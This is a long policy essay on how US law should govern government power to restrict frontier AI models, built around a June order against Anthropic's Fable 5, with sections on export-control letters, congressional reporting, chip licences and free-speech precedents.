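The companies that an even-handed law would bind are also the most likely to help write it, and David Sacks has long argued that Anthropic exploits this. In October 2025, while he was the White House's AI adviser, he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He claims that Anthropic frightens the government into strict rules that Anthropic can afford and its smaller rivals can't. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration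 in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes that Vice President Vance had suggested something similar about companies that ask for regulation. By August 2026 Sacks was calling the idea of an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

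Anthropic has a large interest in the outcome. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, relays reports that the company's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion, that investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and that it was preparing to go public. Amodei's essay promises "substantial financial backing" for the company's proposals. After June, Anthropic was also the only American developer that had lost two models to the kind of order its framework would restrain, although it published the framework before it lost them.

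Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the biggest developers and favour smaller ones. The framework's thresholds support this. Anthropic's reported revenue is about 130 times the revenue threshold, and a start-up that stays below both financial limits would have no duties. Reports and evaluators are also a minor cost for a company that spends $1 billion a year on research. Waiting for clearance could cost more, as Sacks says, and a delay would hurt a company with one main product more than it would hurt Google.

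The exemption for small firms means that if two companies train equally dangerous models and only one is large, the law covers only the large one. Anthropic can defend using size as a rough guide to who can build such models, but the law would still treat similar cases somewhat differently, and this inconsistency grows as training gets cheaper.

Two other parts of the framework fit Sacks's theory better. The first is the power to order a developer to restrict a model already in use. Developers that publish their weights could never carry out such an order, so the large ones might stop publishing their best models, which compete with Anthropic's. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models, but the framework doesn't explain how this power would do so. The second is a request that companies watch for distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better model's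 answers, and share what they find with the government and each other. That protects both security and the sales of whichever company has the better model.

Kahn compares AI with restaurants. San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000, though he accepts that chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is less helpful for an industry where entry costs billions and regulation is not the main barrier.

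Large companies may be better at weakening a law than at using it against rivals. CSIS found that the state AI bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did, while stricter bills failed. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* gives a second-hand account that disagreements with Anthropic held up a bipartisan Senate bill in July. If so, one company had enough influence to delay the bill, whatever its reasons.

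Leaving the rules to the President doesn't remove this influence. The Brennan Center cites media reports that Sacks, a venture capitalist who had by then left his White House post, helped persuade Trump to shelve the May draft of the executive order. Sacks reportedly dropped his opposition after officials shortened the review period. The Center also says that some developers gave large sums to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions. Companies lobby Congress too, but a bill has a public text, and opponents can see which clauses changed. Anthropic's wording deserves close examination because of the charge of capture, but that charge is a poor reason to prefer a framework that its largest competitors discussed with officials in private.

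### A way to contest the facts

In June the two sides disagreed about whether the bypass gave attackers anything new, and Anthropic had no official before whom it could argue this technical question. The June order has the same gap. The Brennan Center observes that nobody knows what happens if the 30 days run out while government testers and a developer still disagree about how serious a flaw is.

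Anthropic's main answer is to require the agency to sue and persuade a judge that a violation had occurred. In an emergency, officials could impose a temporary restriction, which would end after a set period unless the court upheld it. This process is slower than an export letter, but the temporary restriction could still stop a model the same day. It also puts the burden of proof on the government. A company that loses its product under an export letter has to bring the lawsuit itself and can't argue that officials reasoned badly.

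Judges know little about software vulnerabilities, and some of the evidence would be secret. Courts already use expert witnesses to handle technical questions in patent cases and closed hearings to handle secret evidence in terrorism trials, though not always quickly or well. In June, a judge could at least have asked why Fable 5 was more dangerous than the competing models that found the same bugs.

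The framework gives developers the right to challenge a restriction but doesn't mention their customers. A hospital that relied on a blocked model, or a firm like Legion LegalTech, would depend on the developer to bring the challenge, and a developer hoping for a quick settlement might not. The Center for American Progress goes further than the framework by calling for disclosure and access to the courts for any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority officials use. That would mean removing ECRA's bar on ordinary review for such cases.

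### Outlasting an administration

The Atlantic Council gives the simplest reason for putting access and security rules in a statute: a president can undo executive measures as easily as he makes them, while legislation also binds the next administration. In the meantime, the Council wants officials to improve their own procedures.

It also admits that a statute can't stop a later administration from acting differently, but a statute can give companies and courts a standard to hold officials to. Bullock argues that Commerce Secretary Lutnick's department might do little with new powers, since he has generally seemed sceptical of concerns about AI safety, but that the powers would be there for officials who took the subject more seriously.

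Congress established the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by statute in 2018. By June 2026, according to the Brennan Center, the administration had cut its staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget, and the agency had gone without a Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. CISA still had its legal duties but had lost many of the people who carried them out. A statute for frontier AI would also need steady funding, most of which Congress decides each year.

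Permanence can also do harm. Bullock worries that the draft he reviewed would lock in a law that is adequate for 2026 but too weak for 2029, and stop the states, which have found it much easier to legislate, from filling the gap.

### Creating a power or confining one

Supporters of a statute want Congress to do different things. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary with the same title as Amodei's essay, calls for authority to block models that goes beyond current law and every bill then before Congress. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that nothing so ambitious was under serious consideration in Washington. Even OpenAI's proposal, made eight days earlier, didn't let its evaluator block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. Other supporters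 are more concerned with a power that officials already use.

| Supporter | Power to stop a model | What the statute should mainly do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amodei | Yes, a new one | Require testing, and let the government block or deter dangerous releases under set conditions |
| Center for American Progress | Yes, temporary | Attach disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override to every restriction |
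| Brennan Center | Possibly, through licensing | Create and fund an independent testing authority |
| Bullock | Not his main concern | Build federal expertise through disclosure rules and enforceable audits |
| Atlantic Council | Only on a written finding of harm | Confine emergency action and define each agency's role |
| Rozenshtein | Leaves the question open | Set standards and a process if the government is going to use such a power |

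The proposals at the top of the table are the most exposed to the objection that they would give a hostile administration more effective powers to abuse. Several of these writers distrust the current administration. The Center for American Progress finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding control over a model's political content as a condition of release. It is awkward to fear this and also ask Congress to give the same officials clear power over releases. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the June order on Amodei's own warnings and wrote that "one reaps what one sows", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

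The usual reply is that officials already have power they can use against companies, and have used it, so a law that set conditions would be an improvement. Anthropic's conditions would help. A court could throw out a demand about political content because it would be unrelated to the four listed risks, although a company waiting to launch a product might give in before a judge heard the case. But Anthropic's framework would also let the agency act when it considers an evaluator insufficiently qualified, and would allow it to make that judgement "qualitatively". Unfriendly officials could reject a company's evaluator and then seek to stop its next release without showing that any model was dangerous. Publishing the required qualifications, or licensing evaluators before a dispute begins, would make this harder.

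Making the regulator independent of the President would also help, but Congress may not be able to do it. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down the job protection Congress had given the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and it has been narrowing such protections since. An AI regulator that Congress designed to be independent might therefore still answer to the President.

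A congressional override has a similar flaw. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a measure through both chambers and sending it to the President, who can veto it and would seldom sign a reversal of his own administration's order. A restriction that expires unless Congress votes to extend it works better, because the President then needs Congress's agreement to keep it, and the restriction ends if they deadlock.

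The reply depends above all on whether the new law replaces the old powers. If Congress creates a careful procedure for blocking models but leaves ECRA as it is, officials in a hurry can still send an export letter, which is easier because it requires no evaluator or judge. To confine the power, the statute has to make its own procedure the only lawful way to take a model off the market. Anthropic evidently saw this by October, when CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* described a draft that would require the Commerce Department to go to a judge and bar every other agency from suspending a model.

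## How delegated export-control power should be exercised and reported

Congress could also leave the export-control power with the Commerce Department and attach conditions to its use. That would need no new regulator, and officials could still act within hours. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could adopt many of the conditions in its own regulations before Congress passed anything. But procedural conditions wouldn't settle whether using an online model counts as an export, and export controls can't cover Americans at home. The practical reason to start here is that Commerce already has this power, used it in June, and could send another letter at any time.

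### Letter, interim rule or full rulemaking

BIS has regulated AI chips by both private notice and published rule, so the two methods can be compared. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay just under the existing limits on sales to China, now needed a licence. The stated risk was that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports that the government later told Nvidia the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". The administration reversed that decision in July.

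The public heard about the H20 restriction because listed companies must tell their investors about such events. Anthropic, still privately owned in June 2026, chose to announce its letter. A small developer that feared annoying Commerce might not disclose its letter, and ECRA, the 2018 export-control statute, doesn't require BIS to publish the letters it sends. Nobody outside the government can therefore be sure how many letters BIS has sent about AI models.

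BIS published its terms for the more powerful H200. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) explains that, under a January 2026 rule, the agency considers licences for Chinese buyers case by case if the applicant meets certain security requirements. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) adds that the rule caps shipments at half of each chip's US sales and requires exporters to certify, among other things, that their customers screen users to keep out the Chinese military. Because BIS had published the rule, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, were soon able to argue that officials would struggle to verify these certifications.

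From January, a Chinese company could look up the conditions for buying an H200, but in June a Canadian engineer could find no published conditions for using Fable 5. One of the two provisions that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cited also carries a presumption that BIS will refuse a licence.

An interim rule, such as the one BIS issued in November on renting out computing power, is often a good compromise. It takes effect immediately, but competitors and customers can read it, and it covers every company in the same position. However, BIS can't draft one within a few hours. A full rulemaking is slower still, but it is the right way to set lasting criteria for AI models because developers, customers and security specialists can criticize a bad draft before it takes effect. Letters are then needed only when the danger comes from one company and BIS must act within hours.

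Letters also tend to multiply. Hoefer warns that each enforcement decision becomes a precedent, and that precedents can add up to a working rule before anyone has defined one. BIS avoided this in 2022. In August it told Nvidia by letter that its A100 and H100 chips needed a licence for China, and six weeks later it published a rule that applied to every maker of comparable chips. Congress could require BIS to publish a general rule for AI models too, for example when it sends a second letter on similar grounds or keeps one in force for six months. An exception would make sense where the facts concern only one company, such as a suspicious customer.

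### Conditions on a letter about a model

The Atlantic Council proposes three reforms, and Commerce could start on some of them before Congress acts.

Commerce should first publish the criteria for using its power. The Atlantic Council wants it to define which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be to count as a national-security emergency instead of a bug to patch, how much notice a company gets, and how the company can appeal an order or have it narrowed. Severity will be the hardest to define. Anthropic's draft measure, which scores a bypass partly on how much it adds to existing tools, could be a starting point if officials tested it themselves. Writing the criteria would at least require officials to decide in advance whether it matters that a competing model can do the same thing, a question nobody had settled in June.

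The Council would also have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, evaluate models, and would let BIS restrict a model only on a written CAISI finding. The cyber-defence agency CISA would supply data on threats. This would only partly separate evaluation from enforcement, because both CAISI and BIS answer to the Commerce Secretary. The Council concedes that CAISI is short of money and has no confirmed director. It also recognizes that companies may stop showing CAISI their models if what they disclose can lead to a ban, so it doesn't want the thresholds for review to depend on voluntary disclosure. Avoiding that dependence will be difficult, since a developer usually knows more about its unreleased model than anyone else does.

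Some evidence is also outside CAISI's expertise. If an intelligence agency learns that Russian military hackers use a model through a front company, CAISI has nothing to test. It would make more sense to ask CAISI what a bypass lets an attacker do, and to ask the intelligence agencies who is likely to get access. Commerce would then have to say which kind of evidence it relied on. In June, Lutnick's letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence while officials talked to Anthropic about a bypass.

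The Council's remaining reform would set a standard of evidence for emergencies. The executive branch would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending public access to a model, and would send that finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

That standard is too strict in one respect. If testers discover that a popular model will write a working attack on hospital systems, officials should be able to act before the harm is broad and ongoing. A finding that serious harm is likely and imminent should be enough for a short order. The renewal test is also too strict, because a danger that hasn't changed may produce no new evidence. A fresh finding that the danger persists would be a better condition. The 30-day limit is sensible. It wouldn't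 have affected the June order, which Commerce lifted after eighteen days, but it would have ruled out an indefinite restriction like the one on the H20.

Notice deserves more attention than the Council's short reference gives it. By Anthropic's account, officials gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Under a fair procedure, officials would describe the fault and allow, say, three days to fix it or show that it is minor, unless they find that an attack is under way or about to begin. They can give this warning in confidence to avoid alerting attackers. Three days is too short to build a good classifier, but it is long enough to run the suspect prompts on other models, the comparison Anthropic later relied on.

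A company that can't fix the fault in time needs a realistic way to get a licence. BIS could drop the presumption of denial for customers in allied countries and publish what a developer must do to serve them, as it did for H200 buyers. The closest thing to this in June was Lutnick's second letter, which exempted a list of organisations but didn't explain how others could join it. BIS could also define a reasonable check on nationality, which Anthropic lacked in June, and give developers time to build one.

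Whether a court can enforce these conditions will depend on how Congress words them. ECRA leaves companies little to argue except that officials broke a specific prohibition, so the statute should contain specific prohibitions. A judge could apply a definite rule such as "no letter shall remain in effect for more than 30 days without a new written finding," but could do very little with a duty to "consider" less drastic measures.

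### What Commerce must already tell Congress

ECRA already requires an annual report. Under section 4824 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the Commerce Secretary must report to Congress by 31 December on the fiscal year that ended in September. The report is unclassified, with an optional classified annex. It has nine subjects, and an is-informed letter (the kind that Anthropic received) isn't among them by name. Four of the nine come closest:

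- The effect of controls in addressing threats to national security. The June order belongs here, but Commerce could cover it in a sentence or leave it inside a general statement.
- A summary of regulatory changes. A letter gives one company a new legal duty without changing the text of any regulation, so Commerce could reasonably leave it out.
- A summary of approved licence applications "to proscribed persons". The letter was a restriction, so it doesn't fit.
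- Efforts to comply with section 4817, the part of ECRA on emerging technologies, including which technologies officials identified and whether they controlled them.

The last of these fits best, because Lutnick cited section 4817 as one of his two grounds. It could also be awkward for Commerce, which doesn't appear to have completed the section's public identification process for frontier models. If the annual report lists no such technology, it will support the argument that the letter exceeded the statute.

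Even a complete report would arrive late. Commerce does not have to report on the June order until more than six months after it took effect. If BIS sent a letter on 1 October, the first day of a fiscal year, the report covering it would be due fifteen months later.

Congress added a second reporting requirement with the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which President Trump signed on 19 August 2025. The act is narrower than its title suggests. Each year, if money is available, Commerce must give the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee a list of every relevant licence application, showing the applicant, item, end user, estimated value and decision. It must also report its end-use checks, in which officials verify where an item went. The first report was due by 19 August 2026.

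The Act covers only end users that are on Commerce's Entity List or Military End-User List and are located in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (Thompson Hine, *President Trump Signs Law Requiring Annual Report on Export Licenses*, 2025). The public gets only the totals. An is-informed letter falls outside the Act because it isn't an application. If Anthropic had applied for a licence to serve a bank in Toronto, that would also have fallen outside the Act, because Canada isn't under an embargo.

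The Export Administration Act, which preceded ECRA, required Commerce to list in its annual report every licence it approved for exports to "controlled countries", with the recipient, type of goods and destination (U.S. Code, 2014). ECRA requires only a summary in its report. The 2025 law restored some of the detail, but for fewer end users and mostly in confidence.

ECRA also requires Commerce to give licensing information to a committee with jurisdiction when its chair or senior minority member requests it, and lets the committee publish confidential information if it finds that secrecy would be against the national interest. This power is considerable, but it works best for members who already know what to ask for, since they can't request a letter they don't know exists.

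### What the chip licences revealed, and when

In December 2025, two weeks after Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks asked Commerce for every license application and for notice of each approval within 48 hours. The two Democrats also wanted a briefing on the chips' military potential before Commerce approved any sales (Reuters, via Newsmax, *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses*, 2025).

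The public got the figures eleven months later, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records on 19 November 2026. They showed that BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, out of 3.4 million that the companies wanted to sell. Tencent accounted for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips.

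Few of the approved chips seem to have shipped. Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by May. In July, the BIS official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The disclosure therefore shows what Commerce was willing to allow, but gives little information about how much computing power China gained.

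It is also unclear how much of the delay was Commerce's fault, since the records stop in May and the committee may have held them for some time, as it has before. Malay Mail's *Huawei, SMIC received billions worth of US tech over six months* (2021) reports that in May the committee received the licensing data it published in October 2021. The data showed that BIS had approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for suppliers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and another 188 worth nearly $42 billion for suppliers of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

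BIS complained in 2021 that "an arbitrary snapshot in time" could politicise licensing and misrepresent the decisions behind it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. That is a fair objection to releases that depend on which politician wants them and when. It also supports regular reports that include licence refusals and actual shipments, because nobody could then choose the date to suit a scandal. Mast's release came during a scandal, three weeks after the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset.

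Megaspeed is the more troubling case for Congress. Lau and colleagues, citing the Times, write that Commerce agents spent months investigating whether the company was smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The timing alone doesn't prove that Nvidia's lawyers influenced the case. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about a year after the handover and less than four weeks after the story broke.

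Under the 2025 law, Congress would have learned little about either case. The required report covers a company on the Pentagon's list only if Commerce has also put it on one of its own two lists, so it could omit approvals for Tencent or Alibaba. Megaspeed falls outside the report, even though it is now on the Entity List, because it is in Singapore, which is not under an arms embargo. The law also requires Commerce to leave out anything that might jeopardise an investigation. That exception is reasonable during an active investigation, but it needs a follow-up. Officials could tell the committees in confidence when they close or transfer an investigation, and explain why.

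Chip licences were decided in secret under a public policy. The June order on Fable 5 became public within hours, but nobody could find the policy behind it. A reporting law for both would have to cover the criteria for decisions as well as the decisions themselves.

### Borrowing from arms sales

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Mast introduced in December 2025, would require Commerce to notify Congress before approving chip licences. His committee passed it by 42 votes to 2 in January. Khawam describes two tiers in that version. For chips such as the H200, Commerce would notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before approving a licence for China or another country of concern, or 60 days during the summer recess. Congress could use the time to pass a joint resolution blocking the export. For more powerful chips, Commerce would have to refuse every application.

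The model for the notice period is the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, under which presidents notify Congress of major weapons sales. Congress originally gave itself the power to stop a sale by a vote of both chambers, without the President's signature. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) ended that method. In that case, the House of Representatives alone had voted, as a statute allowed, to reverse the immigration authorities' decision to suspend a man's deportation. The Supreme Court held that a vote that changes the legal rights of people outside Congress is lawmaking, so it has to go through the same steps as a bill.

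In 1986, Congress changed the arms-sales law to require a joint resolution to block a sale. The President can veto the resolution, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval under the law, none of which has blocked a sale. In 2019, both chambers passed three against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him.

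Khawam nevertheless thinks the system works, because the important bargaining happens earlier and in private. The State Department usually shows a proposed sale to the committees 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. If a chair or senior minority member objects, the department generally waits and negotiates. This practice has no legal force, and in February 2025 the administration ignored a committee hold and went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. An administration that dislikes the AI OVERWATCH Act might never adopt such a practice. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority.

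BIS approved the 879,868 chips on 21 applications, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), and the committees could handle 21 notices in six months.

But the arms-sales procedure suits approvals, where the seller loses some business during a month's wait while the weapon or chip stays in the country. If Commerce had to wait 30 days before sending a letter restricting a dangerous model, the model would stay on sale throughout the emergency. It makes more sense for officials to act first and report within days, with the restriction ending automatically unless they renew it. The most useful part of the arms-sales procedure here is early, confidential consultation, which officials could have tried with the committees while they were pressing Anthropic on 12 June.

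### The defence bill

In July, Senator Jim Banks got a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Mast had offered his text as an amendment in June, but *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the defence bill the House passed had no comparable provisions. Senate Democrats later blocked the Senate's bill in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

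Negotiators revived the measure in the final package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it and two other bills on 3 December. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. As of 4 December the negotiators had not released the text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

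Accounts differ on the length of the chip ban. Lau and colleagues described it on 1 December as permanent, while Eastland's later report says it lasts at least 18 months for Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. It is also uncertain whether Congress would keep the power to block individual licences. Banks's summary of his July version, in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), mentions only a certification, which makes an official answerable for a statement but gives Congress no vote. Commerce would have to assure Congress that selling less advanced chips wouldn't reduce American supply, breach existing controls on users or allow unauthorised remote access.

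All three bills concern chips or the machines that make them. Based on their public descriptions, none would require Commerce to tell Congress about a letter restricting a model.

### A report on the June order

If the reforms had been in force on Friday 12 June, when Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., the 48-hour deadline would have fallen at 5:21 p.m. on Sunday. That is tight but feasible if officials had to write the finding before signing the letter, because the finding would make up most of the report. *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that a Senate bill on AI contractors would allow more time, giving companies 72 hours to tell the Defense Department about an acute risk and the department another seven days to tell Congress. Commerce would need less time because it would be reporting its own decision.

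The report should go to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, which oversee BIS, and to the committees the Atlantic Council names. The public part could follow within a week. The table shows what each part might have contained.

| Subject | Public part | Annex |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The two provisions Lutnick cited, and whether officials had identified the technology as section 4817 requires | None needed |
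| What is the export | Weights, particular outputs or any remote use | None needed |
| Who loses access | Foreign persons everywhere, and the treatment of Anthropic's own staff | Names of suspected users |
| Technical finding | What the bypass adds to what other models can do, and who tested it | The prompts, the exploit code and any classified comparison |
| Risk of diversion | The countries and type of military user | Intelligence sources and suspected routes |
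| Warning given | When officials first called, what fault they described and how long they allowed | Notes of the calls |
| Way out | The fix that would end the order, and how to apply for a licence meanwhile | Details of the acceptance test |
| End date | 12 July, unless Commerce makes a new finding | None needed |

The annex would have to protect company secrets as well as classified information. Publishing the Amazon researchers' prompts would have helped attackers even if no official had classified them. Anthropic should see the whole technical part, through staff with security clearances where necessary, because it had to fix the fault.

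Commerce could have published most of the public column without harm. A foreign intelligence service learns nothing useful from the time of a phone call or the section number of a statute. The comparison with other models is the hardest entry to publish because it might point attackers to a weaker product, so Commerce could reasonably leave out those models' names.

Commerce would also have had to give two updates. On 26 June it would have explained which safeguards now justified releasing Mythos 5 to about a hundred institutions, and how others could apply. On 30 June it would have listed what Anthropic had promised in return for the order being lifted. The Atlantic Council's account of Lutnick's letter that day mentions commitments to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic published its own, longer list. An official list would show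 which promises were conditions and what happens if the company breaks them.

Officials may fail to report. War on the Rocks observes that Congress can't directly force a disobedient administration to follow a statute and must rely on budgets, hearings or impeachment instead. A time limit can help enforce the reporting requirement. If the order lapses when the committees haven't received the report by the deadline, officials have a reason to send it, and a judge needs only to compare two dates to decide whether the order is still in force.

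Commerce can publish the public column without a new law. The annual report due on 31 December 2026 is the obvious place for it, because that report covers the fiscal year that ended on 30 September, which includes the June order.

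## The case against any federal power to hold back a model

Some critics think that neither the President nor an agency should decide which AI models the public may use, even under a careful statute. They argue that a model is a means of expression, that holding one back achieves little when similar ones are a few months behind, and that foreign customers will avoid a supplier whose government can cut them off. These objections are independent, so someone who thinks free-speech law does not apply to AI models might still find a restriction pointless.

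### Permission to publish

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the President's chief economic adviser, compared a possible review of AI models to the approval of new medicines. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, replied that a model is an information product, closer to a publication than to a drug. American law generally lets people publish and then punishes fraud, defamation or incitement. It seldom requires them to get permission first, a requirement lawyers call prior restraint. Castro points out that even the narrow rule that former national security officials must submit their books for review has caused years of disputes.

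People already use AI to speak and to learn. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, notes that activists can use it to reach audiences in other languages, and that about a third of generative AI users in September 2023 used it to learn about various topics.

A company that can't sell a model until officials clear it has a strong reason to please them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration could start with conditions that serve the public and later impose ones that restrict speech. Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written for Cato, that the risk of retaliation is particularly high for a product people use to create expression.

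Yet Londoño supports some federal rules. He thinks an approval process like the one for medicines would be a mistake, but still better than the unpublished criteria and private negotiations of June. He ends by asking Congress for a law limited to significant risks. He objects mostly to official discretion, which a good statute could reduce.

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The people who use a model may have a better claim than its developer, because theirs doesn't depend on whether a machine can speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda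 from abroad, because the law interfered with their right to receive it.

### What the encryption cases decided

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Posting the code online could count as exporting it.

The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption method with its source code, and he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel in California held that the source code was speech, because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas to each other. They also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not let a court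 review a refusal. The panel relied on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film-censorship case, under which a censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a ban in place, and prove there that the ban is justified.

The *Bernstein* ruling was narrow. It didn't cover object code, and the judges said that not all software is expressive. Lawyers still quote the opinion, but it isn't binding precedent because the full appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government rewrote its rules before the rehearing, and the trial court dismissed what was left of the case in 2003.

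Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code but would need a licence to export the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech but held that officials may regulate what the code does if they can show that the rule serves a substantial interest, isn't aimed at suppressing ideas, and burdens no more speech than it needs to. The court sent the case back because the rules had just changed, so it never decided whether the old ones met this test.

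A model's weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's code, because almost nobody can read them for ideas. A dispute about a model under *Junger* would depend on evidence of whether the restriction reduces attacks and whether a narrower one would be enough. *Freedman* concerns procedure, and an export letter with no end date that the company must go to court to remove is hard to reconcile with it. Anthropic's proposal that an agency should have to sue and prove its claim comes much closer to satisfying *Freedman*.

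The government, rather than a court, ended most of the encryption controls. It had dismantled them by 2000, after knowledge of cryptography spread through academic publications and open-source software and industry pressure grew, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The controls also did lasting damage, because companies had put deliberately weak encryption into the products they exported, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it.

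A closed frontier model is easier to control than encryption software was, at least for a while. In 1995 MIT Press printed the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book, which anyone could take abroad and scan. Nobody outside Anthropic can copy the weights of Fable 5 that way. The encryption precedent fits open-weight models much better, because people can copy them as freely as they copied PGP.

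### When the danger is mass harm

The Supreme Court has never banned prior restraint outright. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), it struck down an order against a newspaper but said the government could still block publication of troopship sailing dates in wartime. In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that exception in peacetime to bar the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, a greater harm than wrongly limiting the magazine's freedom. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

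The same reasoning could apply to a model that would help people with little training start an epidemic. Ordinary speech law relies on punishment after the fact, which works when the threat of it deters people and a court can repair most of the damage. That threat would not deter an attacker who is willing to die, and a court could not repair most of the damage from a disease that has already spread.

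The Supreme Court has also deferred to Congress on less extreme dangers. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups even in peaceful skills, such as using international law to settle disputes. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it unanimously upheld a law banning an app with 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court accepted Congress's concern about the data the app collected as a reason unrelated to what people said there.

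A statute that restricts models with a specific dangerous ability would therefore probably survive if it required officials to demonstrate that ability. But the exception requires evidence of mass harm. A test showing that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen might be enough, while a bypass that gets a model to find a few bugs that competing models also find would fall far short. Officials who held up a model because they disliked its politics should lose under *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), which bars them from coercing companies to suppress speech, although the company would have to prove the motive.

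### How far behind the alternatives are

Two weeks after the June order, Uren (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026) argued that freely available models had closed the gap with restricted ones. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just called on organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren took this to mean the agencies no longer believed anyone could limit AI's offensive abilities to well-meaning users. If he is right, holding back a model mainly hurts the people who comply with the restriction.

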